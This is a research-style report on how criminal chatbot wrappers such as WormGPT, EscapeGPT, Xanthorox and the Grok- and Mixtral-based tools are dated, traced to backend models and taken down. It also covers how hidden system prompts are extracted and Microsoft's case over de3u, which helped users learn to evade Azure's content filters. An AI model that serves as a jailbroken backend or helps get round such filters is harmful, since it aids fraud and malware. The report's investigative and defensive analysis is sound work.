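A single date range is misleading for a service like WolfGPT. Its seller first advertised it in July 2023, its backend model disappeared on 4 January 2024, and the advertisement was still up in March. A collector who dated the service by its advertisement would include at least two months when it could not have worked. Buyers' reviews might not reveal the error, since WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT all had favourable ones.

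The dates when a seller's shop page is online can differ from the dates when the service is available. In June 2024, Lin and colleagues could still open the shop pages for XXXGPT, WormGPT and BLACKHATGPT, although WormGPT's developer had already announced its closure and the team had paid for BLACKHATGPT without ever receiving it.

A prompt can be older than the service that uses it. EscapeGPT went on sale in August 2023 for $64.98 a month. The researchers recovered part of its instructions, which resembled a prompt freely available on JailbreakChat. If the seller copied that prompt, its text existed before EscapeGPT and was still usable after EscapeGPT's website closed. As with the JailbreakHub families, the resemblance alone does not prove copying.

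Lin and colleagues also used Jaccard similarity to compare code written by the paid services with code that GPT-3.5 wrote in response to 96 public jailbreak prompts. Code from five of the services had an average similarity of 0.17 to 0.19 with code from other services, and 0.20 to 0.26 with code from the public prompts. The highest single score was 0.84, between a piece of MakerGPT's code and one produced with a public prompt. But the public prompts produced 3,908 responses and the services only 146, so there were more chances of finding one close match among the public responses. The averages are a better guide, and they differ only slightly. The comparison suggests that customers could have got similar code for free, but it does not show that the sellers used those particular prompts.

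A collector needs the first and last dates of the advertisement, the service and the prompt, and the date the backend model was retired. A chatbot's creation date does not show when its prompt was written, because the owner may have copied an older prompt on the first day or written a new one months later.

### Did reporting the chatbots get them removed?

Lin and colleagues reported their findings to FlowGPT in October 2023 and to Poe in November. By March 2024, 87 of the 125 chatbots on Poe and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT remained. Poe had asked for the names of the chatbots, while FlowGPT had not replied.

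Poe lost about 30% of its reported chatbots and FlowGPT about 14%, but the difference doesn't show that Poe's moderators were responsible. Ten chatbots disappeared from FlowGPT without any sign that the company had read the report, and owners may have deleted some of the chatbots themselves. The researchers also had no comparison group of similar, unreported chatbots, so nobody knows how many would have disappeared anyway. They conclude that no clear evidence links the removals to their disclosure. A stronger test would be to report a random half of the chatbots first and compare the two halves a month later, though this would leave harmful chatbots online for longer.

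*GPTRACKER* provides better evidence that reporting had an effect. The researchers reported 1,804 custom GPTs to OpenAI on 11 September 2024, and 1,316 of them were gone by the next visit, on 25 September. Removals had been steady in the earlier rounds, so the disclosure is the most likely explanation for the jump. However, OpenAI also published an update on its safety and security practices on 16 September, and the researchers left no custom GPTs unreported for comparison. Their data also shows only that a custom GPT had become unavailable, not who took it down.

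*GPTRACKER* found five builders who created another rule-breaking custom GPT after one of theirs had disappeared. One of them published a custom GPT with "jailbroken" in its title on 31 May 2024. It was gone when the researchers checked on 31 July, and on 3 August the same account published another with the same title minus that word. The researchers found these cases by comparing dates within each account, so they would have missed any builder who opened a new account. The system prompts were hidden, so they could not tell whether the replacement had the same instructions as the original.

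### Identifying the backend model

Source code gives the best evidence of a backend model, because it contains the name of the model that the program calls. Network traffic is weaker evidence if the wrapper runs on the seller's server, because a customer's computer can record what it sends to that server but not what the server sends to a model provider. For example, EscapeGPT's traffic included a field with the name of GPT-3.5, but the server could have ignored that field and used another model.

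Lin and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to recognise models by their responses. The six initial candidates were OpenAI's Davinci-002, Davinci-003 and GPT-3.5, along with Pygmalion-13B, GPT-J and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored. They sent each candidate the same 20 requests for malicious code, six times each at 21 settings of temperature, which controls how much a model's responses vary. Six of the 15,120 queries failed, leaving 15,114 responses.

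Two programs then turned the ordinary language and the computer code in each response into lists of numbers, and a neural network learned which patterns went with which model. To test it, the researchers divided the responses into five parts, trained the network on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested every part. Precision was 0.87, which means that 87% of the responses attributed to a model really came from it. Recall was also 0.87, so the classifier correctly attributed 87% of each model's responses. (Both figures are averages across the models.)

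The figure of 0.87 may be too favourable for real wrappers. Every model gave up to 126 responses to each of the 20 requests. If the researchers divided the responses at random, the network had been trained on many answers by the same model to the same request. A wrapper may also add a jailbreak prompt, which can change a model's style. However, an investigator can collect many responses from one wrapper, and the most frequent attribution should be more reliable than any single one.

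The classifier attributed DarkGPT to Davinci-003, EscapeGPT to GPT-3.5 and FreedomGPT to Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored. All three results agreed with earlier clues from the sellers' claims, the traffic and a code repository. Random guessing among the six candidates would have had a 1 in 216 chance of matching all three clues, so the agreement is meaningful, even though one of the paper's tables lists EscapeGPT as using an uncensored model, which does not fit GPT-3.5.

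The classifier can only choose among six candidate models, so if Harbour Cook ran on a seventh, the classifier would still attribute its responses to one of the six, and might do so consistently. This matters for DarkGPT because the explanation for its closure depends on which backend model it used. If the study had recorded that DarkGPT stopped on exactly 4 January, the date would have been good independent evidence that it used Davinci-003. But the study does not give the day, so the model's retirement explains the closure only if the classifier and the seller's claim were right.

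Newer methods have the same limitation, although some show how close the best match is. A program called LLMmap sends a model a fixed set of questions and measures the distance between its answers and those of known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used it to test three resellers that claimed to offer official models. These resellers are not jailbreak tools, but they raise the same question about which model is behind a name. Of the 24 models tested, 11 failed. Two of the resellers claimed to supply GPT-5, but the nearest match for both was GLM-4, a smaller open model. The distances were 20.9 and 23.5, compared with 13.1 for the official GPT-5, so even the nearest match was not especially close. The true backend may have been a model that was not among those LLMmap compares against.

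Zhang and colleagues also tested LLMmap on six connections whose backend models they had chosen themselves. It was right 96% of the time, wrongly flagging 3% of the honest cases and missing 5% of the substitutions. The three substitutes were models that LLMmap had already identified in the resellers' results, so this test does not show how it handles an unfamiliar one. The researchers say that a match supports an identification but does not prove it. A check can also soon be out of date, since a reseller can change models the next day. By the time the researchers wrote their paper, four of the 17 resellers on their original list had closed.

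Other methods need much less text or no direct questions. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) repeatedly asks a model for a one-word answer, such as a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages, and uses the frequencies of the answers as a fingerprint. One product sold under a company's own brand was indistinguishable from Qwen, an open model. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on attacks by AI agents, describes a method that identifies the model behind an attack from the commands the model types. It identified the right model family in 98% of sessions, but again from a fixed list of seven models.

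For older wrappers, all these methods depend on saved responses, because investigators can no longer query a retired model. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues point to a fixed version of a public repository that holds the 15,114 responses, the trained classifier and output from the three services. Investigators can therefore still repeat the identification of DarkGPT, although DarkGPT and Davinci-003 are gone.

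Many wrappers still cannot be traced to a model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* examined the settings pages, user discussions and network traffic of 188 web services that advertised uncensored text generation, and could identify backend models for only 65. Most of the services confirmed to use an uncensored model offered a choice of several models, so it may be a mistake to look for a single backend model. One role-play service had renamed two downloadable models, and the researchers identified the originals from users' conversations on Discord.

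### Recovering hidden prompts

Of the 198 free chatbots, 143 displayed their jailbreak prompts, a total of 127 different prompts. The other 55 hid theirs, but Lin and colleagues got 54 of those chatbots to disclose their instructions and recovered 52 different prompts.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A First Look at GPT Apps*, followed three stores for custom GPTs over ten months and found that outsiders could easily get nearly 90% of the hidden system prompts they sought. They also found considerable copying between chatbots. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) still described the protection as too weak to prevent unauthorised clones. A prompt can therefore spread even if its author never publishes it, and the first public copy may come from someone who extracted it.

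A recovered prompt is less reliable evidence than one read from a page, because a model may shorten, reword or invent the text it returns. Lin and colleagues measured this by trying their method on the 143 chatbots whose prompts were visible, and recovered 133 prompts (93.01%). On average, the recovered text scored 0.88 for similarity of wording to the original and 0.83 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is a perfect match.

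The wording scores of 0.88 and 0.83 are less impressive than they look, because the study used Jaro–Winkler similarity, which can be fairly high even for unrelated long prompts. This measure counts the characters that two texts share in roughly the same positions, with a bonus for a matching start. A character can match another up to about half the text's length away, so nearly every letter in a long prompt will have a match. The measure is also more generous than the edit-distance similarity used for JailbreakHub, giving "kitten" and "sitting" a score of about 0.75 instead of 0.57. The study gives no scores for mismatched pairs, which would have shown how much of the reported scores reflects accurate recovery.

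There is also no direct check on the 52 hidden prompts. Owners who hide a prompt may take other steps to protect it, so their chatbots could behave differently from the 143 in the test. Without an original for comparison, an invented but convincing prompt counts as a successful recovery. The recovered texts are good evidence that these chatbots carried jailbreak instructions and of what those instructions were broadly about. They are poorly suited to content hashes, or to a strict similarity threshold such as the 0.95 that Xie and colleagues used, because an apparent edit may be a recovery error.

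### The ethics of buying the services

Lin and colleagues' university ethics board approved the study and, because the purchases were controversial, helped write guidelines for dealing with sellers. The researchers always asked for a free sample first, bought nothing from sellers who provided one, and did not try to identify anybody. On Poe and FlowGPT they used a single account, stayed within the daily limits and deleted their conversations after each session. They argue that the benefits to society far outweigh a small additional risk of harm, and cite earlier cybercrime research that also involved purchases.

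One objection is that the money went to people who sell tools for fraud, including three who took payment and delivered nothing. Asking for free samples reduced the payments but did not eliminate them. The researchers also had to hide their purpose, because sellers who suspected them would not deal with them. The sellers did not consent to this deception, though an ethics board can judge it acceptable.

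Researchers can learn a good deal without paying, from advertisements, public chatbots and users' discussions, but they cannot easily learn whether a paid service works. When Lin and colleagues checked in March 2024, 24 of 25 advertisements were still online. The advertisements gave little sign that most of the products had stopped working, which the researchers could tell because they had obtained the nine services.

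## One name on unrelated tools, 2023–2025

WormGPT was a chatbot that a Portuguese programmer began selling to cybercriminals in June 2023 and closed that August. Other sellers soon adopted the name. By the end of 2025 it had appeared on at least three later products and on websites that apparently sold nothing. Researchers have found no link between the later products and the original developer. Anyone who tracked WormGPT by name alone would see a single tool that ran, with interruptions, for more than two years.

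### The 2023 tool

Accounts of when the original WormGPT began differ by several months. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) dates the announcement to March 2023 and the public release to June, both on HackForums. Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, put the launch in March, while Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, puts it in July. These dates probably refer to different events. For example, Cybersixgill's *New WormGPT crimeware generates malicious code and phishing lures* describes a 14 July advertisement on a Russian-language forum. But a collector who relied on names and start dates might list three releases.

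Most accounts say WormGPT was built on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021, but they rely largely on what the sellers said. The member who posted the July advertisement named GPT-J when another member asked about the model. In August the developer, known on HackForums as "Last", told Krebs on Security (2023), a news site about cybercrime, that WormGPT had used GPT-J since its launch, but declined to discuss where its models came from.

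The developer also claimed to have done only 30 to 35 percent of the work and said other programmers did the rest. One of them could have relaunched the tool later under a different account, which makes it harder to rule out that a later tool came from the original.

WormGPT's description changed during its short life. The first HackForums thread promoted it for illegal uses. By August that thread was gone, and a new advertisement presented the service as a privacy-focused alternative to ChatGPT. Its Telegram channel had also used the name "blackhatgpt", which the operators called a joke. WormGPT closed on 8 August, the day Krebs on Security published its article. According to Simonovich, its makers blamed the media exposure.

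### Later sellers of the name

By late September 2023, Kaspersky had identified a series of websites that appeared to sell fake access to WormGPT (*Suspected phishing that mimicks WormGPT surfaces on the Darknet*, 2023). The sites differed in design, price and payment method, and some demanded money before a supposed free trial. Kaspersky could not be certain that they were fraudulent, but WormGPT's original developers had warned buyers about impostors. A failed purchase, like the one Lin and colleagues made, therefore doesn't show whether the buyer dealt with the original developers or with somebody else using the name.

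In mid-2024, Sancho and Ciancaglini reported in *Surging Hype* that criminal shops were selling an "original" version 1, an "advanced" version 2 and an "ultimate" version 3. The shops did not explain the differences, and the researchers could not tell whether the versions continued the old project. Three more products followed on forums and Telegram.

| First reported or advertised | Product | Backend model | Evidence for the backend model |
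|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Original WormGPT | GPT-J | Sellers' statements |
| Mid-2024 | Versions 1, 2 and 3 | Not reported | None |
| 26 October 2024 | WormGPT from the account "xzin0vich" | Mixtral | Recovered system prompt and chatbot's replies |
| 25 February 2025 | WormGPT from the account "keanu" | Grok | Chatbot's replies and recovered system prompts |
| 27 September 2025 | WormGPT 4 | Not disclosed | None |

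Unit 42 found that the chatbot used the plain name WormGPT, while its Telegram channel called it "WormGPT 4". Unit 42 chose the longer name to distinguish it from other sites. The price list included the full source code, so a buyer could have used it to open another service under any name.

Ciancaglini and Sancho also found several WormGPT chatbots on FlowGPT and multiple Telegram channels using the name. They consider the chance that any newer service descends from the original "vanishingly small". Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) states that the modern variants share no code with the original, but presents no code comparison. A change of backend model would not show whether a service descends from the original, since the same wrapper can switch models. The safest conclusion is that nobody has shown that any newer service does, and that a famous name gave unrelated sellers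 an obvious reason to use it.

### What Cato Networks found

In June 2025, Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, published the results of testing the chatbots that xzin0vich and keanu sold, both of which worked through Telegram. Simonovich asked each chatbot what it was, then requested a phishing email and a script for stealing passwords. Each chatbot produced both. Simonovich then set out to extract information about the models behind them.

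Keanu's chatbot mentioned Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* reports that Simonovich bypassed the chatbot's restrictions to see the first 200 tokens it had processed. Simonovich recovered a system prompt a few days later and a different one a few days after that, by which time the creator had tried to stop the chatbot from revealing its instructions.

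That edit suggests that somebody was maintaining the wrapper and wanted to keep the prompt secret. It also shows why a recovered prompt needs a date, since two collectors who used the same product a few days apart would have had texts with different content hashes.

The system prompt from xzin0vich's chatbot contained an instruction not to answer as the standard Mixtral model, which the French company Mistral AI makes. This would be an odd instruction to give any other model. Simonovich considered that it could have been left over from an earlier version or planted to mislead, but concluded that the chatbot ran on Mixtral because it also gave technical details of Mixtral's design.

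The chatbot said that its model used two experts for each token and had eight key-value heads. Experts are smaller networks within the model, and key-value heads are parts of the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. Both figures are right for Mixtral, but also for Grok-1, which xAI released for download in March 2024. A language model also cannot look up its own design, so the chatbot may have repeated figures from its training data or prompt, or guessed. The figures therefore add little to the evidence from the system prompt.

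A chatbot can also be wrong about its own identity. A model trained on another model's responses may give the other model's name, and a developer can put a false answer in the system prompt. If Harbour Cook's developer added an instruction to answer "Grok" when asked about the model, visitors would see that reply with any backend. Comparing the chatbots' ordinary responses with those of known models, as Lin and colleagues did with a classifier, would have been a more independent check.

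Based on Simonovich's evidence, Grok and Mixtral were likely the backend models at the time of testing. The evidence includes no payment or registration records that could show whether one person held both forum accounts, and nothing in it links either account to Last.

### When a provider can check the answer

Xanthorox, another chatbot sold to criminals, is a rare case in which this kind of evidence can be tested. Its developer announced it in October 2024 and advertised it, at $300 a month, as a custom model running on private servers. In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo repeatedly asked it which model it ran on, and it named Google's Gemini Pro.

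They also recovered the same system prompt on several attempts, and the chatbot sometimes produced it without being asked. Repetition makes it less likely that the model invented the text, but a planted statement would recur just as consistently. The jailbreak in the prompt was a better clue, because a developer who had trained an unrestricted model would have had little need for one. The reply naming Gemini also contradicted the seller's advertising, so the seller had no obvious reason to plant it.

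Google then confirmed to the researchers that Xanthorox had been using its models. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that Xanthorox ran on several commercial and third-party AI products, including Gemini, so the chatbot's answer was correct but incomplete.

Sancho and colleagues had also inferred the version, Gemini Pro 1.0, because the chatbot's output gave its context limit as 72,000 tokens. This is doubtful because Google's published limit for the first Gemini models was about 32,000. Google confirmed the use of Gemini but not the version.

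Descriptions of KawaiiGPT, a free tool first identified in July 2025, conflict in a similar way. Its promoters presented it as a custom-built model, according to Unit 42, which did not determine whether that was true. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe it as a wrapper around commercial models such as DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2. Nobody has similarly identified the model behind WormGPT 4, and its developers neither confirmed nor denied using somebody else's.

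### One tool under several names

The reverse case, in which one tool has several names, is harder to document because a successful change of name leaves little to search for. The original WormGPT's "blackhatgpt" channel is a clear but minor example, known only because the operators mentioned it.

Sancho and Ciancaglini report that a seller using the name CanadianKingpin12 was selling a chatbot called DarkBERT and four others with very similar capabilities, all in a single post that disappeared after a week. They suspected a scam. The products may have been one wrapper under several labels, or they may not have existed. Although one seller advertised all five, their similar advertised features don't prove that they were the same tool.

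The same seller promoted FraudGPT as a successor to WormGPT, according to Abnormal AI's *What Happened to WormGPT and What Are Cybercriminals Using Now?* Some observers speculated that one group had made both, because their features and marketing were alike. But FraudGPT had appeared by 25 July 2023, two weeks before WormGPT closed, so the seller may have called it a successor just to attract WormGPT's customers.

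DarkBERT was also the name of a legitimate research model that a cybersecurity company had trained on dark web text. Simonovich lists DarkBERT among the criminal tools and says it was reportedly trained on dark web data. The criminal seller may have made that claim, but the description fits the research model so well that the two may have been confused.

Ciancaglini and Sancho cite an investigation that traced Xanthorox's operator to a failed partnership with a group using the WormGPT brand. If that is right, some of the people involved were connected, but that does not make Xanthorox a renamed WormGPT.

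Rapid7 describes most "GPT" labels in this market as disposable and says sellers change them to avoid takedowns or recover from a bad reputation. It doesn't follow a specific tool through such a change. Its list of smaller tools in 2026 includes DarkGPT, EscapeGPT, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and BadGPT, all of which Lin and colleagues had found out of service in March 2024. New sellers may have taken the old names, or the old operators may have returned with new backend models. A timeline built from names would hide the interruption and could not show which explanation is right.

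### Look-alike and cloned chatbots in public stores

Reused names are also common among ordinary chatbots, where researchers have measured them on a much larger scale. Xie and colleagues searched for "squatting" chatbots, which have the same name as a popular chatbot or a slightly altered version of it. They took the 1,000 top-ranked chatbots from a third-party index of OpenAI's store and found 7,119 chatbots in their data with exactly the same name as one of these.

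To find altered names, the researchers wrote a program that generates variations in 14 ways, such as removing punctuation, adding "pro" or an emoji, or changing the order of the parts. They first tried it on ten popular names, and it produced 14,520 variations and found 206 candidates. For the same names, an older program designed for mobile apps produced 625 variations and led to 28 look-alikes.

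For the full 1,000 names, the paper reports 5,834 look-alikes in one place and 5,187 in another. Of the larger total, 3,294 had the original name's parts in a different order. Reordering is weak evidence of imitation when a name consists of everyday words, such as "AI Homework Helper". After the researchers removed very common names, 654 popular chatbots and 2,871 look-alikes remained. About half the original count therefore came from names that different developers could easily have chosen independently.

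Xie and colleagues searched for cloned chatbots by comparing descriptions as well as instructions. They found 8,765 chatbots with descriptions identical to another's, about eight times the number with identical instructions. Comparing instructions with embeddings flagged 2,113 of 12,048 chatbots (17.5%), while comparing them by edit distance flagged about 4%. Paraphrasing explains only part of this difference, because the embedding test included identical texts and the edit-distance test excluded them.

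The final counts across the six stores were 3,509 look-alikes and 9,575 clones. Only 227 chatbots were highly similar to another in name, description and instructions together. This suggests that matching by name and matching by text mostly find different chatbots, although missing data makes the overlap look smaller than it is. Only 10,358 of the 662,294 chatbots from OpenAI's store had instructions long enough for the edit-distance test.

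Manual checks found rule violations in 65 of 347 look-alikes (18.7%), compared with 4.9% of the clones. A familiar name was therefore the better warning sign, although most look-alikes had broken no rule.

### What happens when researchers count names

Counting by name can give an estimate that is too low or too high. The table of WormGPT products lists seven labelled versions under one name. These could be as few as two separate tools, because only the products from xzin0vich and keanu were demonstrably available for the same study with apparently different backend models. The others could be earlier or later stages of those two. All seven could also be separate tools, and the Telegram channels and FlowGPT chatbots would add more.

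The errors can also cancel out and leave the total correct. Suppose Harbour Cook's developer renames it Galley Cook, and a stranger then launches a new chatbot called Harbour Cook. Anyone tracking the services by name would correctly count two, but would credit the stranger's chatbot with the original Harbour Cook's history and treat Galley Cook as new.

Kaspersky's *Cybercrime AI experimentation in the dark web* (2024) reports nearly 3,000 posts in 2023 about illegal uses of ChatGPT or about tools that rely on AI. This figure measures discussion and would be a poor estimate of how many tools existed, because one notorious product can generate hundreds of posts while a tool with a few discreet customers may generate none.

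A more reliable record would store the name, the seller's account, the address, the recovered prompt and the evidence for the backend model as separate, dated observations. A researcher could then link two entries for a stated reason, and undo the link if the reason proved wrong.

### Revoking access to Grok and Mixtral

The two products that Simonovich examined left xAI and Mistral in different positions. xAI hosts Grok, and outside programs reach it with an API key, a code that identifies the customer's account. In The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, Simonovich said that xAI could in theory recognise the Grok wrapper's system prompt and revoke its key, but that the operator could then try again. Neither company responded to The Record's requests for comment, so it is not known whether xAI acted.

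Google disabled all the Xanthorox accounts and developer projects it had identified. This could cut off the service's access to Gemini without closing it, because it also used other companies' products. In June 2026, Rapid7 still described Xanthorox as an emerging platform and showed its price list, although a price list is not proof that the service worked.

A hosted model also leaves records that could help identify the wrapper's operator, such as the account behind the API key and the requests sent with it. But Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a black market in stolen API keys, so the account holder may be a victim of the operator.

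Mistral has less control because it cannot recall downloaded copies of Mixtral and receives no record of how people use them. If xzin0vich rented a server or used another company's hosting service, that company could still shut the wrapper down, but Simonovich's findings do not show where the model was running.

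## Removed code, surviving copies and a court case, 2024–2025

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia federal court on 19 December 2024. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme*, the company accused them of using stolen API keys and custom software to make thousands of prohibited images. The software included de3u, an image client that users operated directly, and a reverse proxy server that relayed their requests to the model. Code and instructions were on several websites, and some of them disappeared after the case began.

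The fullest public account is Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on 27 February. It contains Microsoft's allegations, which the court has not necessarily accepted.

### How the tools worked

The keys belonged to customers of the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. Each key is a string of 52 random letters and numbers, and anyone who has it can send requests at the customer's expense. Microsoft noticed the misuse in late July 2024. It alleges systematic theft from several customers, but does not know exactly how the defendants obtained all the keys.

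Microsoft alleges that de3u turned a user's description into a request for DALL-E, OpenAI's image model. The reverse proxy forwarded the request to Azure, saved the resulting image on a rented Amazon computer, and returned the response to the user. Together the two programs formed a wrapper with DALL-E as its backend model. Microsoft does not describe a built-in jailbreak prompt like the one in EscapeGPT. Users wrote their own prompts, and de3u showed them when Azure rejected one, which allegedly helped them learn how to avoid the filters.

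The proxy logged prompts and content-filtering results. Azure also stores prompts and images for up to 30 days to detect abuse, unless Microsoft has exempted the customer. Requests from late July would therefore have been gone from Azure by the end of August, almost four months before the lawsuit, unless Microsoft had made separate copies.

The images also contained metadata that identified Azure as their source. De3u could replace this metadata with its own, so an image found elsewhere might not show which service had made it. According to Microsoft, the copies that the proxy sent to the Amazon computer still had the original metadata.

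### Code on several hosts

| Location | What Microsoft alleges was there |
|---|---|
| Page on Rentry, a text-hosting site | The code needed to run de3u |
| GitHub | De3u's source code |
| A second code-hosting site | The reverse proxy |
| GitHub, under a different account | A version of the proxy adapted to Google's cloud service |
| A separate domain, later seized | Part of the proxy network |
| Rented Amazon computer | Images saved by the proxy |

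No single removal could have eliminated all of this. Deleting the Rentry page would have left the source code on GitHub, and closing the GitHub repository would have left the proxy running. Microsoft also alleges that two other defendants had versions of the proxy that could reach Azure and several other companies' services. The teiss article *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google among the suspected targets.

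That makes at least four versions of the proxy, though Microsoft does not explain how it established that they were related. It calls the later ones "implementations" and cites no comparison of their code. The GitHub version shares a project name with the one on the second code-hosting site, but that is weak evidence that they are related, as the history of WormGPT shows. The Google version could be a copy with a few changes or a largely new program.

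The age of de3u is also uncertain. Kowatek's *Microsoft Sues Hacking Group Exploiting Azure AI for Harmful Content Creation*, a repost of an article from The Hacker News, says the GitHub account that held de3u was created on 8 November 2023, but this does not show when anyone wrote the code.

The court filing contains errors in a name and a date, so a search for the exact name or date could miss the relevant passage. It spells the seized domain two ways, and the request for an injunction uses the version with a missing letter. The signature page is dated 27 February 2024, about ten months before the lawsuit began, but the court's stamp has the correct year.

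### From aliases to people

Microsoft's original complaint identified the defendants by their websites, stolen keys and GitHub tools. By February 2025, the company had linked four aliases to named people. For each alias, the amended complaint lists items the person could allegedly use, such as a repository or proxy domain.

Some of these connections are visible in the addresses. One alias matches the name of the GitHub account that held the Google version of the proxy, and the account name for de3u contains another. Such matches are useful leads, but anyone can open an account under someone else's alias. Microsoft attributes several of its identifications to "investigation and discovery" but doesn't describe the records behind them.

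Microsoft alleges that two of the four people had access to the tools and control over them, but alleges only access for the other two. Someone with access to a repository might have written the code or joined later as a collaborator. A diagram in Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* places the person linked to de3u's repository among the "providers", who modified and supplied tools, rather than the "creators". Control of a repository may therefore not show who wrote its code.

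After the filings became public, an anonymous poster on a discussion board claimed that one member of the group had leaked a real name through Git, the program most developers use to record changes to code. This is plausible because Git stores an author's name and email address with every recorded change. A programmer who forgets to use an alias will publish their real name with the code, and every fork will preserve it. Microsoft showed the post as an example of the group's reaction but did not say whether it had relied on the post.

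Microsoft also reports that its lawyers received emails in which suspected members blamed one another. One email described a proxy with more than 3,500 users. The senders knew the group, but they had reasons to exaggerate other people's roles.

Counting the defendants is difficult for similar reasons. The original complaint covered ten "Does", a placeholder for unidentified defendants. The amended complaint describes Does 8, 9 and 10 as newly discovered, so these numbers may not refer to the same people as before. Its title lists Does 4 to 10 alongside the four named people, but several of its claims also include Doe 3. Microsoft had dropped its claims against Doe 2 to avoid complications if a criminal case followed, but it could bring them again later.

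### Linking copies of code

Git's commit identifiers and file hashes are stronger evidence of whether two repositories are related than their names or descriptions. Git saves changes in steps called commits and gives each one an identifier, a long code calculated from the project's files, the author's name, the date, a short message and the previous commit's identifier. It also calculates a hash of each file's contents.

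Suppose Harbour Cook's developer publishes a repository with three files: the system prompt, the program and a standard open-source licence. The first commit, on 3 March, adds all three. The second, on 10 March, corrects an error in the program. Other people then copy the repository in different ways.

| What happens | Commit identifiers | Content hashes of the current files |
|---|---|---|
| A fan forks the repository | Both match | All three match |
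| The developer renames it Galley Cook | Both match | All three match |
| A stranger uploads only the current files to a new repository | None match | All three match |
| The stranger edits the prompt and the program | None match | Only the licence matches |

The fork includes both original commits, so both identifiers match. A third commit by the fan would get a new identifier, but the first two identifiers would stay the same. Two unrelated projects have practically no chance of sharing an identifier by accident. The match shows that the repositories share part of their history, but not whether the same person runs both.

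Renaming a repository doesn't change its commit identifiers because Git doesn't use the repository's name or address to calculate them. A collector who saved the identifier of the 10 March commit could recognise the project as Galley Cook, even on another website.

The stranger's upload breaks this connection. The new repository has a single commit with a different author and date and no earlier commit, so its identifier is new. The developer could discard the old history the same way. Changing the author's name in the first commit would also break the connection, because it changes that commit's identifier and therefore the second commit's, which depends on it. The files' content hashes would still match.

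A standard licence appears in many unrelated repositories, so finding it in two of them is not evidence of a connection. A long, unusual system prompt in both is much better evidence. The difference would matter for de3u, because Microsoft alleges that its makers used an existing open-source package, and other programs built on that package could share many files with de3u.

Content hashes can also miss a copy that looks identical to a reader. Windows and Linux programs often mark the end of a line differently, and converting a file from one style to the other changes its hash. A collector can reduce this problem by converting all files to one style before hashing them.

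Once the stranger edits both the prompt and the program, only similarity is left to connect them to the originals. Edit-distance similarity works reasonably well for the prompt, but a programmer can change many characters in code without changing what it does. Consider these two lines:

`reply = ask(question)`

`answer = ask(query)`

Turning one line into the other takes 11 single-character changes, and the longer line has 21 characters, so their similarity is 1 − 11/21, or about 0.48, although they do exactly the same thing. Some programs that detect copied code therefore replace all names with a placeholder. Both lines then become `name = name(name)` and match perfectly. But `total = add(price)`, which has nothing to do with chatbots, also matches them, so a match of this kind is persuasive only when it continues over many lines.

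None of these methods reliably shows which copy came first. A commit's date comes from the author's computer, and the author can set it to any day. If the stranger backdated the new repository to January, it would appear to be two months older than Harbour Cook. An independent archive's date is safer, because it shows that the code existed by then.

### What code archives keep

Software Heritage, which the French research institute Inria launched in 2016, is a large archive of public source code. Its crawlers copy files and commit history from GitHub and other hosts, and record the date of each visit. The archive identifies files and commits from Git repositories by the same hashes Git uses, so someone with a surviving copy can check whether the archive holds the same material under another name.

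If Software Heritage archives the Harbour Cook repository on 5 March and the developer deletes it on 12 March, the archive will have the first commit but not the correction of 10 March. If it then archives the fan's fork in April, it will also have the correction. That commit includes the identifier of the first, so a collector can put the two in order. The collector still can't be sure that the developer wrote the correction, since the fan could have made it and entered the developer's name.

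Deletion does less damage to code than to a forum post, because one surviving fork can restore the project's entire history up to when the fork was made. GitHub also leaves public forks online when the owner deletes the original, and makes one of them the new parent of the rest.

However, Software Heritage can't copy private repositories, and it misses public ones that appear and disappear between its visits. It preserves code but not the surrounding discussions, where users might have reported that a wrapper had stopped working. It can also remove material after a legal request. GH Archive has recorded public activity on GitHub since 2011, including the creation of forks, so its records can show that a copy existed even after the code is gone.

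Neither archive would have a complete record of a tool like de3u. The Rentry page was an ordinary web page, so only a web archive might have a snapshot of it. The proxy's list of stolen keys, its logs and its saved images were presumably on private servers. Someone who recovered all the public code could study how the tools worked, but couldn't find out who had used them or what those users had made.

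### How GitHub's removals treat forks

Most public information about removals from GitHub concerns complaints under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US copyright law. Under GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*, the company quickly disables a whole repository if the complaint covers all of its contents. GitHub cannot disable individual files, so when a complaint covers only part of a repository, it first asks the owner to make changes. If the owner agrees, the repository may look complete to later visitors even though material is missing.

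GitHub usually leaves forks online unless the complaint includes them. It introduced this rule in October 2014, in *A Better DMCA Process*, and still tells complainants in its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* that disabling the original will not automatically disable its forks. The rule makes sense because the owner of a fork may have removed the disputed material. But a complaint against Harbour Cook alone would leave the fan's complete copy available.

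Since March 2021, GitHub has sometimes acted against an entire network of forks. According to its notes on published complaints, it does so if people are actively forking the original when the complaint arrives and the complainant has listed every known fork. Such action would not cover the stranger's version of Harbour Cook, because its owner uploaded the files separately, or copies on other websites, even if they have the same commit identifiers.

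GitHub processes hundreds of DMCA takedowns a month and publishes the valid notices, which can preserve a repository's address and the date of the complaint after the code has disappeared. It replaces some addresses with the word "invalid", for example if the reported content was already unavailable when GitHub reviewed the notice. A missing address therefore does not show that a repository never existed.

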